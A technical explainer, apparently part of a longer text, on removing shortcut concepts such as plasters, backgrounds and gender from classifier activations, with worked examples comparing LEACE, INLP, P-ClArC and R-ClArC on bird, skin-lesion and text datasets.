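LEACE can delete far fewer dimensions than INLP. *LEACE* describes an experiment on removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the parts of speech partly predictable, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions.

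### Why the head may still use the shortcut

Linear guardedness concerns averages over a whole dataset, so the shortcut can still affect single images. Take the two-dimensional example again, where the task feature was present in 90% of images with the shortcut and 15% of those without. Projecting out the pattern CAV, (0.8, 0.6), leaves one coordinate:

−0.6 × shortcut + 0.8 × task feature

The coordinate's average is 0.12 in both groups, so the guarantee holds. But inserting the shortcut into any image still lowers the coordinate by 0.6, which will change the output of even a linear head that relies on it.

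*LEACE* reports a similar gap. After the method removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a linear classifier still recognised some professions more reliably for one gender than for the other. The overall gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the corrected representations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes guardedness over the whole dataset from guardedness within each task class. Ravfogel and colleagues had already adapted INLP to this problem by training each round's classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

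A non-linear head can also use information that no linear method detects. Suppose that after the correction one coordinate *x* is 1 in all images with plasters, while in images without them it is 0 two-thirds of the time and 3 one-third of the time. Both groups average 1, so the means are equal. A head with one non-linear layer can compute

max(0, *x*) − 1.5 × max(0, *x* − 1)

which is 1 for every image with a plaster and 0 for every other image. Even a single cut-off at 0.5 would classify 83% of the images correctly if the groups were equally large. This is possible because the guarantee covers convex losses and not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about rankings, since a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal.

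Real representations also keep non-linear information about a concept after its linear directions are removed. After 35 rounds of INLP on words with male or female associations, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. That network was trained to find gender, but an image classifier's head is trained before the correction and may not use the remaining information. Testing the classifier on an attacked test set can show whether it does.

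*Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes an erasure method that replaces the linear classifier with a neural network and uses that network's gradients for the projection. However, *LEACE* cites earlier work in which a correction fitted to one type of non-linear classifier did not protect well against others. It conjectures that blocking all non-linear classifiers without destroying useful information is intractable.

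### Choosing the layer

Linear methods have limits, which is one reason to intervene late in the network. In a standard ResNet18, only pooling and one linear layer follow the last convolutional block, while VGG16 has three further layers with non-linear steps between them. Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for the input of the final linear layer, which they retrain after the projection. A retrained linear layer can't easily pick up the concept again, except for the differences within classes described above.

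Anders and colleagues applied A-ClArC at the input and at layers 4 and 10 of VGG16 to test how the best layer varies between shortcuts. It worked best at the input for a jigsaw pattern printed over the picture, and at layer 10 for mannequin heads, which vary in position and pose.

In one example, P-ClArC suppressed the task feature instead of the shortcut when it was applied at the wrong layer. Some pictures of stoles have rounded corners, and all of these show the same person in the same blue stole. Applying P-ClArC at layer 4 made the corners less important to the network. Applying it at layer 10 made the blue stole less important, and the corners gained weight in the heatmaps. The learned direction probably contained both features, and each layer represented one of them more clearly than the other.

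An engineer can also correct every layer. *LEACE* does this in language models through concept scrubbing, which corrects the first layer's activations, computes the next layer's activations from them, corrects those, and continues through the last layer. The order matters because each correction changes the input to all later layers. INLP deletes too many dimensions to be usable at every layer.

### Replacing a cue's activations layer by layer

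Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how the effect of a local correction depends on depth. They used two datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, the background (land or water) correlates with the type of bird, and in UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. For each image, they made a copy without the visual cue and ran both versions through the same network. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's location from the copy, put them into the original run, and let the network finish. They then computed the share of the cue's effect that the replacement had undone:

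*W* = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

Suppose the class score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, *W* is 0.9 and the cue's effect is almost gone. If replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, *W* is 0.1.

Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on both datasets. In 86.2% to 93.1% of the image and cue pairs, depending on the network and dataset, *W* fell below a threshold and stayed low for several consecutive layers. They call this "evidence lock-in". The median point at which lock-in began was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. In 79.6% to 88.5% of the pairs, the difference between the two runs had spread beyond the cue's location before *W* fell.

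One correction method estimates the best layer to correct for each image and reconstructs what the activations at the cue's location would be without the cue. The original network stays fixed, but two small added networks must be trained on pairs of images, and the method needs a mask of the cue's location even at test time. On Waterbirds, worst group accuracy was 75.8% without correction, 91.4% with the best single layer for all images, and 93.8% with a layer chosen for each image. On UrbanCars, the figures were 47.7%, 73.9% and 77.3%.

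These results don't show that removing a concept direction at a late layer fails. Wang and Lu replaced activations at particular locations, whereas P-ClArC removes a direction from the whole activation, including locations the cue's signal has spread to. Some lock-in also comes from the network architectures. Each late position in a ResNet-50 combines information from a large part of the image, and a vision transformer collects image information in a separate vector, which the replacement leaves untouched. A late projection can still remove the part of the spread signal that lies along *v*, but it can't undo changes the cue has caused in other directions.

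## Why removing one direction damages correlated features

P-ClArC leaves other features unchanged only if they lie at right angles to the direction it removes. Removal can damage a useful feature because the estimated direction is wrong, because the network encodes two features along overlapping directions, or because the classifier needs the concept to recognize one class even though it is a shortcut for another.

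### Three causes of damage

The estimated shortcut direction is wrong when the shortcut and the task feature co-occur in the images used to compute it. In the two-dimensional example, the true shortcut direction was (1, 0), but the pattern CAV was (0.8, 0.6). The network represented the two features in orthogonal directions, so removing (1, 0) would not damage the task feature. The remedy is to estimate the direction from better data, such as paired images.

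Better data don't help if the network itself represents the shortcut and the task feature along overlapping directions. Researchers call this overlap entanglement and usually measure it by cosine similarity. Suppose the shortcut moves activations along (1, 0) and the task feature moves them along (0.6, 0.8). Removing the exact shortcut direction then reduces the task feature to (0, 0.8).

Some entanglement is hard to avoid near the output. A linear head computes a class score as the dot product of the activation and the class's weight vector *w*, so every feature that raises the score has a positive component along *w*. If the shortcut and the task feature each have a cosine of 0.8 with *w*, each lies about 37° from it, so they are at most 74° apart and their cosine with each other is at least 0.28.

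Bareeva and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the ResNet18 they trained on birds with a green box. The pictures with the box were labelled class 1, and clean pictures of class 1 birds also scored high along the box direction. Co-occurring features can't easily explain this, because the direction came from paired images. Removing the direction pushed clean class 1 birds towards class 0 or across the boundary, which fits the collapse in clean accuracy described earlier.

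The third cause is that the same direction can be a shortcut for one class and a valid feature for another. In the earlier example of horses and striped hurdles, the network might use a single stripe direction to recognize both horses and zebras. Removing it with P-ClArC would then harm zebra classification, even if the direction were estimated exactly and no other concept overlapped with it.

To find the cause of the damage, an engineer can re-estimate the direction from paired images and repeat the removal. If the damage disappears, it probably came from co-occurrence. If it remains only in classes that need the concept, the concept is probably a valid feature for those classes. Damage that remains in other classes suggests entanglement.

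### Two formulas for the damage

Putting the P-ClArC formula into a linear head with weights *w* shows how much the score changes:

change in score = −(*w* · *v*)(*v* · (*a* − *z*))

The first factor measures how strongly the head uses the removed direction. The second measures how far the image lies from the reference point along that direction. A clean image keeps its score if either factor is zero, and otherwise its score changes even though it has no shortcut to remove. Changing *z* shifts all scores by the same amount, so it can move images across a fixed cut-off but can't change the differences between their scores.

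With several classes, each class has its own *w*, so removing a direction changes their scores by different amounts. Suppose the component along the stripe direction is 2 for the zebra weights and 0.5 for the horse weights. If a zebra image's features lie 1 unit beyond the reference point along that direction, the removal lowers its zebra score by 2 and its horse score by 0.5. A zebra score that was 1.2 above the horse score is then 0.3 below it.

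The damage to a single feature depends on its cosine with *v*. Let *u* be a vector of length one for the feature, and let ρ be its cosine with *v*. The projection turns *u* into *u* − ρ*v*, and the component of this along the original feature is

*u* · (*u* − ρ*v*) = 1 − ρ²

The remainder also has a component perpendicular to *u*, with length |ρ|√(1 − ρ²). The head may respond to this component as if it were another feature.

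| Cosine ρ | Kept along the feature's own axis | Sideways part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

When a feature overlaps only slightly with the removed direction, the removal shifts the feature sideways much more than it shrinks it. At a cosine of 0.1, the feature loses only 1% of its length along its original direction, but it gains a perpendicular component about 10% as long as the original feature.

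### The loss with a frozen head

In the two-dimensional example, *v* = (0.8, 0.6), *z* is at the origin, and the head has weights *w* = (1, 1), so it counts the shortcut and the task feature equally. The dot product *w* · *v* is 1.4. The table shows the head's scores before the correction, after removing the learned direction, and after removing the true one.

| Image | Before | (0.8, 0.6) removed | (1, 0) removed |
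|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut only, (1, 0) | 1 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Task feature only, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Both features, (1, 1) | 2 | 0.04 | 1 |

The task feature has a cosine of 0.6 with *v*, so the projection turns (0, 1) into (−0.48, 0.64). The feature keeps 0.64 along its own axis, but the −0.48 acts as a negative amount of the shortcut and lowers the head's score to 0.16. If the head's cut-off is 0.5, it now rejects all four images.

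The correction can make a head depend on a shortcut it never used. With weights (0, 1), the shortcut contributes nothing to the score before the correction and −0.48 after it, so the shortcut now counts as evidence against the class.

### What refitting the head could recover

Removing (0.8, 0.6) leaves one coordinate, −0.6 × shortcut + 0.8 × task feature. It is 0 for images with neither feature, −0.6 for the shortcut alone, 0.8 for the task feature alone, and 0.2 for both. A new head with a cut-off at 0.1 perfectly separates images with the task feature from those without it. The frozen head's scores are this coordinate multiplied by 0.2, so moving its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.02 would give the same separation without a new head.

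Noise makes the recovery much less complete, because images with both features are now only 0.2 from images with neither, whereas the task axis previously separated them by 1. With independent noise of variance 0.1 on each axis, as in the earlier filter example, a head using only the task axis would misclassify about 6% of images before the removal. Afterwards, a head with its cut-off at 0.1 misclassifies about 38% of the images with both features or neither. If half of all images have the shortcut, these two groups make up 87.5% of the data, and the overall error is about 33%.

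A real layer has hundreds of dimensions, and the task feature may affect many of them. Refitting the head lets it use what remains of the feature in the other directions, but can't restore information that was only in the removed direction.

How a projection rearranges the remaining activations matters little if the head is refitted afterward. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proves that its erasure method and LEACE lead to the same predictions once a linear head is refitted without a penalty on its weights. The same holds for any two projections that delete the same directions. P-ClArC with a pattern CAV deletes the same direction as LEACE, so LEACE's smaller change to the activations helps mainly when the head is frozen.

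### Why a concept classifier uses the task feature

Filter CAVs can include the task feature even when the network keeps it separate and the concept classifier doesn't need it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this under assumptions that favour a correct filter:

- The activation consists of two separate blocks of numbers. Changing the shortcut in the input changes only the shortcut block, and the other block holds the task features.
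- A linear classifier can detect the shortcut perfectly from the shortcut block alone.
- Among the examples closest to that classifier's boundary, the task block also separates those with the shortcut from those without it.

They also assume that the layers before the chosen one are frozen, that the activations are centred on zero, and that training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the closest example. Support vector machines maximise the margin, and logistic regression approaches the same solution after long training on separable data.

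To see why the filter tilts, put the closest example with the shortcut at (1, 0.5) and the closest one without it at (−1, −0.5). A filter along the shortcut axis has a margin of 1. Rotating it by an angle θ towards the task axis changes the margin to

cos θ + 0.5 sin θ

A small rotation by θ reduces the first term by about θ²/2 and increases the second by about 0.5θ, so it always increases the margin. The margin is largest at an angle of about 27°, where it is 1.12. Accuracy is 100% both before and after the rotation.

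An example further from the boundary doesn't stop the filter from rotating towards the task axis, even if its task feature has the opposite sign. An image at (3, −0.5) is still 2.46 from the rotated boundary. But with an image at (1, −0.5), any such rotation would reduce the margin. One melanoma with a faint plaster can therefore keep the task feature out of the filter, although a hundred with large plasters would not.

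Kumar and colleagues show that the condition on the closest examples is also necessary if the shortcut block has only one dimension. The running example doesn't meet this condition because the shortcut's value is always 0 or 1, so the exceptions are as close to the boundary as the other images. The maximum-margin filter is therefore the true direction, (1, 0).

### What repeated projection destroys

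Projecting out a tilted filter mixes the two blocks, as in the example of the head with weights (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts profession without using gender. After the projection, two people with the same profession but different genders can fall on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary. Later projections can't undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse.

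Each round of INLP shortens the activations as long as its new classifier finds a direction that earlier rounds haven't removed, so enough rounds reduce them to zero. Removing any 512 independent directions from a layer with 512 dimensions would do the same, however they were chosen.

The more practical problem is INLP's stopping rule. INLP keeps removing directions until a new linear classifier predicts the shortcut no better than guessing. In the running example with groups of equal size, the task feature alone predicts whether the shortcut is present with 87.5% accuracy, so INLP can't stop while a linear classifier can still use the task feature in this way.

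Adversarial removal has a similar problem. It trains the network together with a concept classifier and changes the layer so that the concept classifier fails. In their proof, Kumar and colleagues add a trainable linear layer after the frozen activations. They show that for a layer that removes the shortcut completely, another layer keeps some of the shortcut, gives the task classifier a larger margin, and leaves the concept classifier's accuracy unchanged. Under further conditions on the examples nearest the boundaries, the layer that keeps some of the shortcut scores better on the training objective.

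### Experiments on text classifiers

All of the experiments by Kumar and colleagues use text. They varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% of examples (no correlation) upwards, on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
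| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For the INLP tests, each classifier was first trained on examples that all had the same concept value, so it could not learn to use the concept. A correct removal should leave such a classifier unchanged. The network was then frozen, and about 20 rounds of INLP were applied.

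On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. On the synthetic data, it fell to 50% even without correlation, so correlation can't be the only cause there. Higher correlation made accuracy fall faster.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the synthetic data, task accuracy first dropped at about the seventh round. By then, changing the sentence length changed the predicted probability by about 25%, even though the classifier had not used length before INLP. An engineer who saw only the lower accuracy might conclude that the original classifier had relied on length.

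Retraining the head after every round reduced the damage, but accuracy on the synthetic data, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE still fell by more than 20% when the labels agreed in over 80% of examples. On the two real datasets, the head was trained for only one pass through the data per round, so longer training might have recovered more accuracy.

The activations did not shrink to zero on the real datasets, contrary to the theorem's prediction. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the language models also encode features unrelated to the concept, which INLP does not target. The classifiers still failed, because INLP removed the features they needed.

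Another test shows why high detection accuracy is weak evidence that a direction represents the concept. Concept classifiers trained on networks that had not learned the concept scored about 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with the task feature, but their accuracy rose with the correlation because they were detecting the task feature.

To test adversarial removal, the researchers measured accuracy on examples that break the correlation and compared it with the accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the concept. The method reduced but didn't eliminate reliance on negation words in MultiNLI, and it didn't significantly reduce reliance on the concept in the other datasets. It also made some classifiers depend on a concept they hadn't used before.

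### How far the results apply to image classifiers

The margin argument doesn't cover pattern CAVs, because they are not classifiers. Co-occurrence alone is enough to tilt a pattern CAV, even when the maximum-margin filter is not tilted, as in the running example. The mixing result applies to any direction with entries in both blocks, including a tilted pattern CAV.

For a yes/no concept, projecting out a pattern CAV makes the two group means equal, so a second pattern CAV computed on the same images would have length zero. Progressive destruction therefore doesn't occur with these CAVs. P-ClArC removes one dimension per shortcut, far fewer than 20 rounds of INLP remove, so the text experiments probably overstate the damage that a single projection would do.

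The damage could also be worse in images because real image networks entangle the shortcut and task features, which the proofs put in separate blocks. In a ResNet18, Bareeva and colleagues found that the directions for plasters, reflections and skin markers were not at right angles to the average directions of the diagnoses in clean photographs. Even a perfect concept classifier would not prevent damage from that overlap.

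The score formula is exact for a ResNet18 corrected just before its final linear layer. For VGG16's non-linear head, it is only an approximation for small changes, with the gradient of the class score replacing *w*. A large correction can also produce activations unlike any in training. For instance, a layer whose outputs are never negative could not produce the −0.48 in the running example.

The test with a classifier that doesn't use the concept would also be informative for images. Bareeva and colleagues corrected networks trained on data with the shortcut, so a change in accuracy can come from both damage to task features and the loss of a cue the network relied on. An engineer could instead train a network only on lesion photographs without plasters, estimate the plaster direction by pasting plasters onto some of them, and apply P-ClArC. Any loss of accuracy on clean photographs would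 then come from damage to task features, because the network never learned to rely on plasters.

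## Removing the direction only when the shortcut is present

P-ClArC changes the activation of every image, including those without the shortcut. Bareeva and colleagues proposed Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC), which checks each image first and removes the direction only if some condition holds. R-ClArC recovers nearly all of the accuracy that P-ClArC loses on clean images. But the removal is the same, so it can still do the same damage to images that trigger it.

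### The algorithm

R-ClArC needs a direction for each known shortcut and a rule that decides which shortcuts to remove from a given image. It classifies an image in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and store the activation *a*.
2. Apply the rule to get *S*, the set of shortcuts to remove.
3. If *S* is empty, pass *a* to the head unchanged.
4. Otherwise, project out the directions of the shortcuts in *S*, using the mean activation of images without any of them as the reference point, and pass the result to the head.

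Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for correcting a shortcut. Under the class condition, the engineer lists the classes that each shortcut correlates with, and the method corrects a shortcut if the uncorrected network predicts one of its classes. Under the detector condition, the method corrects a shortcut if a linear classifier detects it in the stored activation. They also tested requiring both conditions.

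The class condition needs the network's uncorrected prediction, so the head has to run twice on any image that triggers the removal. The second run adds little computation in ResNet18, which has a small head. The detector condition doesn't need the second run if the detector works at the same layer as the correction.

The detector is a support vector machine, which gives a filter CAV, while the removal uses a pattern CAV from paired images. This fits the earlier finding that filters are better for recognising a concept and patterns for describing how it changes the activations.

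The class condition also helps when one class's shortcut is a valid feature of another. For example, the rule can remove the stripe direction when the network predicts "horse" but keep it when the network predicts "zebra". Bareeva and colleagues list some finer conditions that they didn't test, such as removing the direction only when the shortcut influenced the prediction, or only when an expert decides that the image needs correcting.

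A three-dimensional example illustrates the method. Clean class 1 points centre on (0, 8, 0) and class 2 points on (6, 1, 1), while two shortcuts move class 1 points to around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). P-ClArC removes both shortcut directions from every point, which pushes many class 2 points across the decision boundary. If the directions and the reference point come from class 1 alone, the average class 2 point moves to about (5.8, 8.0, −0.7), which is closer to the clean class 1 average than to the original class 2 average. R-ClArC avoids this because class 2 points rarely trigger the removal.

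### What a perfect detector can't fix

Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with the learned direction (0.8, 0.6), a head that weights both features equally, and a cut-off of 0.5. P-ClArC made this head reject all four kinds of image. With a perfect detector, the scores are:

| Image | Uncorrected | Corrected if the shortcut is present | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | Reject |
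| Task feature only | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Shortcut only | 1 | −0.12 | Reject |
| Both features | 2 | 0.04 | Accept |

The correction fixes the prediction for the image with only the shortcut but makes the prediction wrong for the image with both features. In this example, 90% of the images with the shortcut also have the task feature, so accuracy on images with the shortcut falls from 90% to 10%. Clean accuracy stays at 100%.

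A perfect detector never triggers the correction on a clean image, so clean accuracy would stay at 100% even if the engineer removed a random direction. With R-ClArC, clean accuracy therefore mostly measures how well the condition works. Judging the direction itself requires images that trigger the correction, preferably from several classes.

### The three test cases

The backdoor dataset is the one described earlier, in which a green box marks class 0 birds mislabelled as class 1. It has 5,000 birds per class for training and validation, and 100 per class for testing. The reported percentages fit a test set of 167 clean images and 33 with the box, so each box image accounts for about three percentage points in the results on box images.

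A second bird dataset has ten classes and ten shortcuts, each a background object in a fixed position relative to the bird. Half of the class 0 training images contain between one and ten of these objects. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks, which are small, so the network may rely on the shortcut objects instead. Every image has at least ten background objects of some kind, so the network can't detect the shortcuts just by counting objects.

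The third dataset, ISIC2019, divides its lesion photographs into eight diagnoses. Plasters correlate with ordinary moles, reflections with benign keratosis (a harmless skin growth), and skin markers with both. The class condition uses these pairs, so the method removes the reflection and skin marker directions when the classifier predicts "benign keratosis".

### How far the directions overlap

There would be less need to limit removal to images with the shortcut if the shortcut directions were at right angles to those of all other features. To test this, Bareeva and colleagues measured how far 500 random clean images lay along the shortcut directions in ResNet18. The values varied considerably and were high for the class 1 birds and the lesions on pale skin mentioned earlier. Pale skin may matter for the diagnosis, so removing that direction could delete useful information.

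The overlap can be much larger. For EfficientNet-B0 and the ten background objects, Bareeva and colleagues report cosine similarities from −0.80 to 0.90 between the shortcut directions and the average directions of the ten classes. The 0.90 is between one of the objects and class 2, although the objects never appear in class 2 training images. By the earlier formula, removing a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a feature leaves only 19% of that feature along its own axis.

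### Accuracy on clean images

The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in percent. R-ClArC uses both conditions together.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor, VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 |
| Backdoor, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| Ten shortcuts, ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 |
| Ten shortcuts, VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 |
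| Ten shortcuts, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| ISIC2019, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| ISIC2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |

P-ClArC loses between 8 and 90 percentage points, and R-ClArC never loses more than about 3.

Some of the P-ClArC results are worse than they look. EfficientNet-B0's 51.5% accuracy on ISIC2019 is what a network would get by giving every image the same diagnosis, if that diagnosis made up 51.5% of the test set. The average F1 of 8.5% that Bareeva and colleagues report supports this. F1 for a class combines the share of the network's predictions of that class that are right with the share of that class's cases that the network finds. A network that always gave this diagnosis would have an F1 of 2 × 0.515 / 1.515 = 0.68 for that class and zero for the other seven, which averages to 8.5%.

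The same seems to happen with the birds. The corrected ResNet18 appears to predict class 0 for every image in the backdoor set. VGG16's 59.9% on clean images and 0% on box images are consistent with a network that always predicts class 1.

The choice of reference point may explain the ResNet18 result. Bareeva and colleagues made their paired images from class 0 birds and defined the reference point as the mean of the images without the shortcut. If those images came from the same pairs, P-ClArC gives every bird the average class 0 value along the box direction. Class 1 birds normally score higher along it, so they would lose evidence for their own class.

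### Why the class condition alone can fail

With only the class condition, ResNet18 stays at 40.1% clean accuracy on the backdoor set, the same as with P-ClArC. The box makes the network predict class 1, so the condition removes the direction whenever the network predicts class 1. But the network also predicts class 1 for nearly all clean class 1 birds, and these are the images that the removal damages. Adding the detector raises clean accuracy to 97.6%, because the detector rarely detects a box in an image without one.

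On held-out images, the detectors were 90.1% to 94.1% accurate for the green box, 88.6% to 97.5% for the ten background objects, and 91.8% to 100% for the three ISIC2019 shortcuts. Errors add up when there are many shortcuts. If each of ten detectors wrongly fired on 6% of clean images, independently of the others, at least one would fire on 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46% of them. R-ClArC limits the damage by removing only the directions whose detectors fired. ResNet18 still had 92.6% clean accuracy with the ten detectors alone.

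A class condition can also miss errors that a shortcut causes. If a network treats the absence of a plaster as a sign of cancer and calls a harmless mole malignant, "malignant" isn't on the plaster's list, so the rule doesn't remove the direction.

### What happens to the images that trigger the removal

On the backdoor set, R-ClArC with both conditions raises ResNet18's accuracy on box images from 12.1% to 97.0%. All of the box images in the test set show class 0 birds, so this gain may not mean the network is fully repaired. If P-ClArC makes this network answer "class 0" for every image, R-ClArC amounts to the rule "if the network predicts class 1 and there is a box, answer class 0", which would get class 1 birds with a box wrong.

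VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 keep their clean accuracy but remain vulnerable to the backdoor. With both conditions, accuracy on box images is the same as without correction, 27.3% for VGG16 and 6.1% for EfficientNet-B0. For VGG16, this is probably because the removal applies only to images the network has already assigned to class 1, and the corrected network assigns them to class 1 again. If so, R-ClArC preserves clean accuracy because it doesn't change any predictions.

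The heatmaps suggest more improvement than the accuracy results do. With both conditions, the share of VGG16's relevance that falls on the box drops from 22.7% to 11.3%, but accuracy on box images doesn't change. Lower relevance on the shortcut is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked.

ResNet18 scores 93.3% on the ten-shortcut dataset both before and after R-ClArC, but this result also needs careful interpretation. Its 3.6% clean accuracy with P-ClArC is consistent with a network that predicts class 0 for every image. If so, R-ClArC would leave the predictions unchanged, because its class condition triggers the removal only when the network already predicts class 0. All test images with the objects show class 0 birds, and the network classifies 100% of them correctly with or without the correction, so the test doesn't show whether the corrected network would recognise a class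 5 bird next to the same objects.

EfficientNet-B0 shows the damage most clearly. On the ten-shortcut dataset, its accuracy on images with the objects is 97.0% without correction, 0% with P-ClArC and 1.5% with both conditions. On real ISIC2019 photographs with shortcuts, its accuracy falls from 83.9% to 60.7% with P-ClArC and to 58.9% with both conditions. On the same photographs, ResNet18 stays at 80.4% and VGG16 rises from 78.6% to 83.9%. Part of EfficientNet-B0's loss on these photographs may come from removing a useful cue, since the shortcuts still correlate with the diagnosis in the test images. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 56 photographs.

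Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that correcting only the images that contain the shortcut can still alter valid concepts in those images, and that removing a single direction isn't always enough to stop a network from using the shortcut.

### When every image has a reflection

The attacked version of ISIC2019 is a better test of the correction because it has a reflection pasted onto lesions of every class. The table shows accuracy in percent, with F1 in brackets.

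| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Detector condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.1 (50.2) | 45.1 (14.4) | 59.5 (52.4) | 46.2 (43.8) | 50.3 (50.2) |
| VGG16 | 20.1 (17.7) | 56.8 (24.3) | 47.7 (32.1) | 27.6 (15.4) | 27.4 (20.8) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 (57.1) | 51.7 (8.5) | 65.7 (53.0) | 59.8 (45.1) | 63.0 (56.3) |

For VGG16, P-ClArC has the highest accuracy, 56.8% against 47.7% for the best condition. Unconditional removal should have an advantage when every image contains the shortcut. But the EfficientNet-B0 row suggests that always giving the most common diagnosis would score about 52% here, so 56.8% is only slightly better. On F1, which gives rare diagnoses the same weight as common ones, the class condition is better, with 32.1% against 24.3%.

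The class condition also gives the highest accuracy for the other two networks. Using both conditions, which worked very well on clean images, barely helps ResNet18 and recovers only 7 points for VGG16. Using the detector alone leaves ResNet18 slightly less accurate than no correction.

The detectors probably miss many of the pasted reflections. In VGG16, the share of relevance on the reflection falls from 46.3% to 21.1% with P-ClArC, but only to 38.6% when a detector decides whether to remove the direction. That detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out photographs, but those contained real reflections, which the network may represent differently from pasted ones. The comparison isn't exact, because P-ClArC also removes the plaster and skin marker directions from every image.

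The best choice depends on how often the shortcut appears in the images the model will classify. For VGG16, the class condition has a clean accuracy of 78.2%, against 63.8% for P-ClArC. Given these and the attacked accuracies, the class condition has the higher overall accuracy unless more than about 61% of images contain a reflection. However, the class condition lowers EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy from 85.3% to 78.6%, while using both conditions lowers it only to 84.4%.

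### Later tests on medical images

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied conditional removal to larger networks and more kinds of medical image. They inserted a different shortcut into one class of each dataset: a black microscope border in photographs of melanomas, a timestamp in endoscopy pictures showing disease (HyperKvasir), and extra brightness in chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart (CheXpert). Their attacked test sets have the shortcut in images of every class. These are the accuracies for a ResNet50, in percent:

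| Dataset | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, P-ClArC | Clean, conditional | Attacked, uncorrected | Attacked, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 87 | 82 | 87 | 28 | 60 |
| HyperKvasir | 97 | 83 | 97 | 60 | 92 |
| CheXpert | 81 | 72 | 81 | 42 | 76 |

These results are better evidence for conditional removal than the bird experiments. Clean accuracy doesn't fall, and attacked accuracy rises by more than 30 points on each dataset. After correction, attacked accuracy is within 5 points of clean accuracy on HyperKvasir and CheXpert, but still 27 points below it on ISIC2019.

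The method works less well in some other networks. For a VGG16 with the microscope border, Pahde and colleagues found that P-ClArC reduced the network's measured sensitivity to it more than the other methods did, but accuracy on attacked images stayed poor. They explain that editing activations after training can suppress a bad strategy but can't teach the network a better one. This limitation would remain if the activations were edited only when the shortcut is present.

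Inserted shortcuts are also unusually easy to detect. Pahde and colleagues ranked images by how far they lay along a filter CAV, then estimated how often a random image with the shortcut ranked above a random one without it. In the last block of ResNet50, this happened at least 99% of the time for all three inserted shortcuts. For real pacemakers in chest X-rays, the figure was 95% in the same block and 86% in the last layer of a vision transformer. In VGG16 it ranged from 70% to 98% depending on the layer, so an engineer may need to detect the shortcut in one layer and correct it in another.

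The ViT-B/16 vision transformer relied heavily on the inserted shortcuts before correction, with attacked accuracies of 27%, 42% and 25% on ISIC2019, HyperKvasir and CheXpert. Pahde and colleagues identify two methods as the most effective for this network, and both fine-tune the weights rather than use either form of projection. Work from 2026 adds little on conditional removal. Delzer and Bender include P-ClArC in their comparison but not R-ClArC, and *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) steers vision transformers away from shortcuts by further training.

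## Making the shortcut direction orthogonal to correlated concepts

Conditional removal protects images without the shortcut, but an image with the shortcut still loses everything else that lies along the removed direction. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) learn directions for many concepts together and penalise any overlap between the directions, so that removing one concept should do less damage to the others.

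### Entangled directions in CelebA and FunnyBirds

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with yes/no labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "blond hair". Erogullari and colleagues trained a VGG16 and a ResNet18 to recognise blond hair, then computed a pattern CAV for every attribute at the last convolutional layer. Attributes that often appear together, such as "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open", had similar directions, while those that rarely do, such as "mustache" and "heavy makeup", had roughly opposite directions.

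Beards and neckties, for example, are visually unrelated, but nearly all the photographs with either one show men, so both directions pick up features of male faces. Moving faces along the necktie direction in an image generator added a necktie, but also things like a mustache or glasses.

In a second test, the researchers controlled how often beaks and tails appeared together in FunnyBirds. They gave 70% of the birds with a certain beak the same tail and split the other 30% equally between two other tails. The directions for the paired beaks and tails also overlapped, although a beak and a tail are separate objects.

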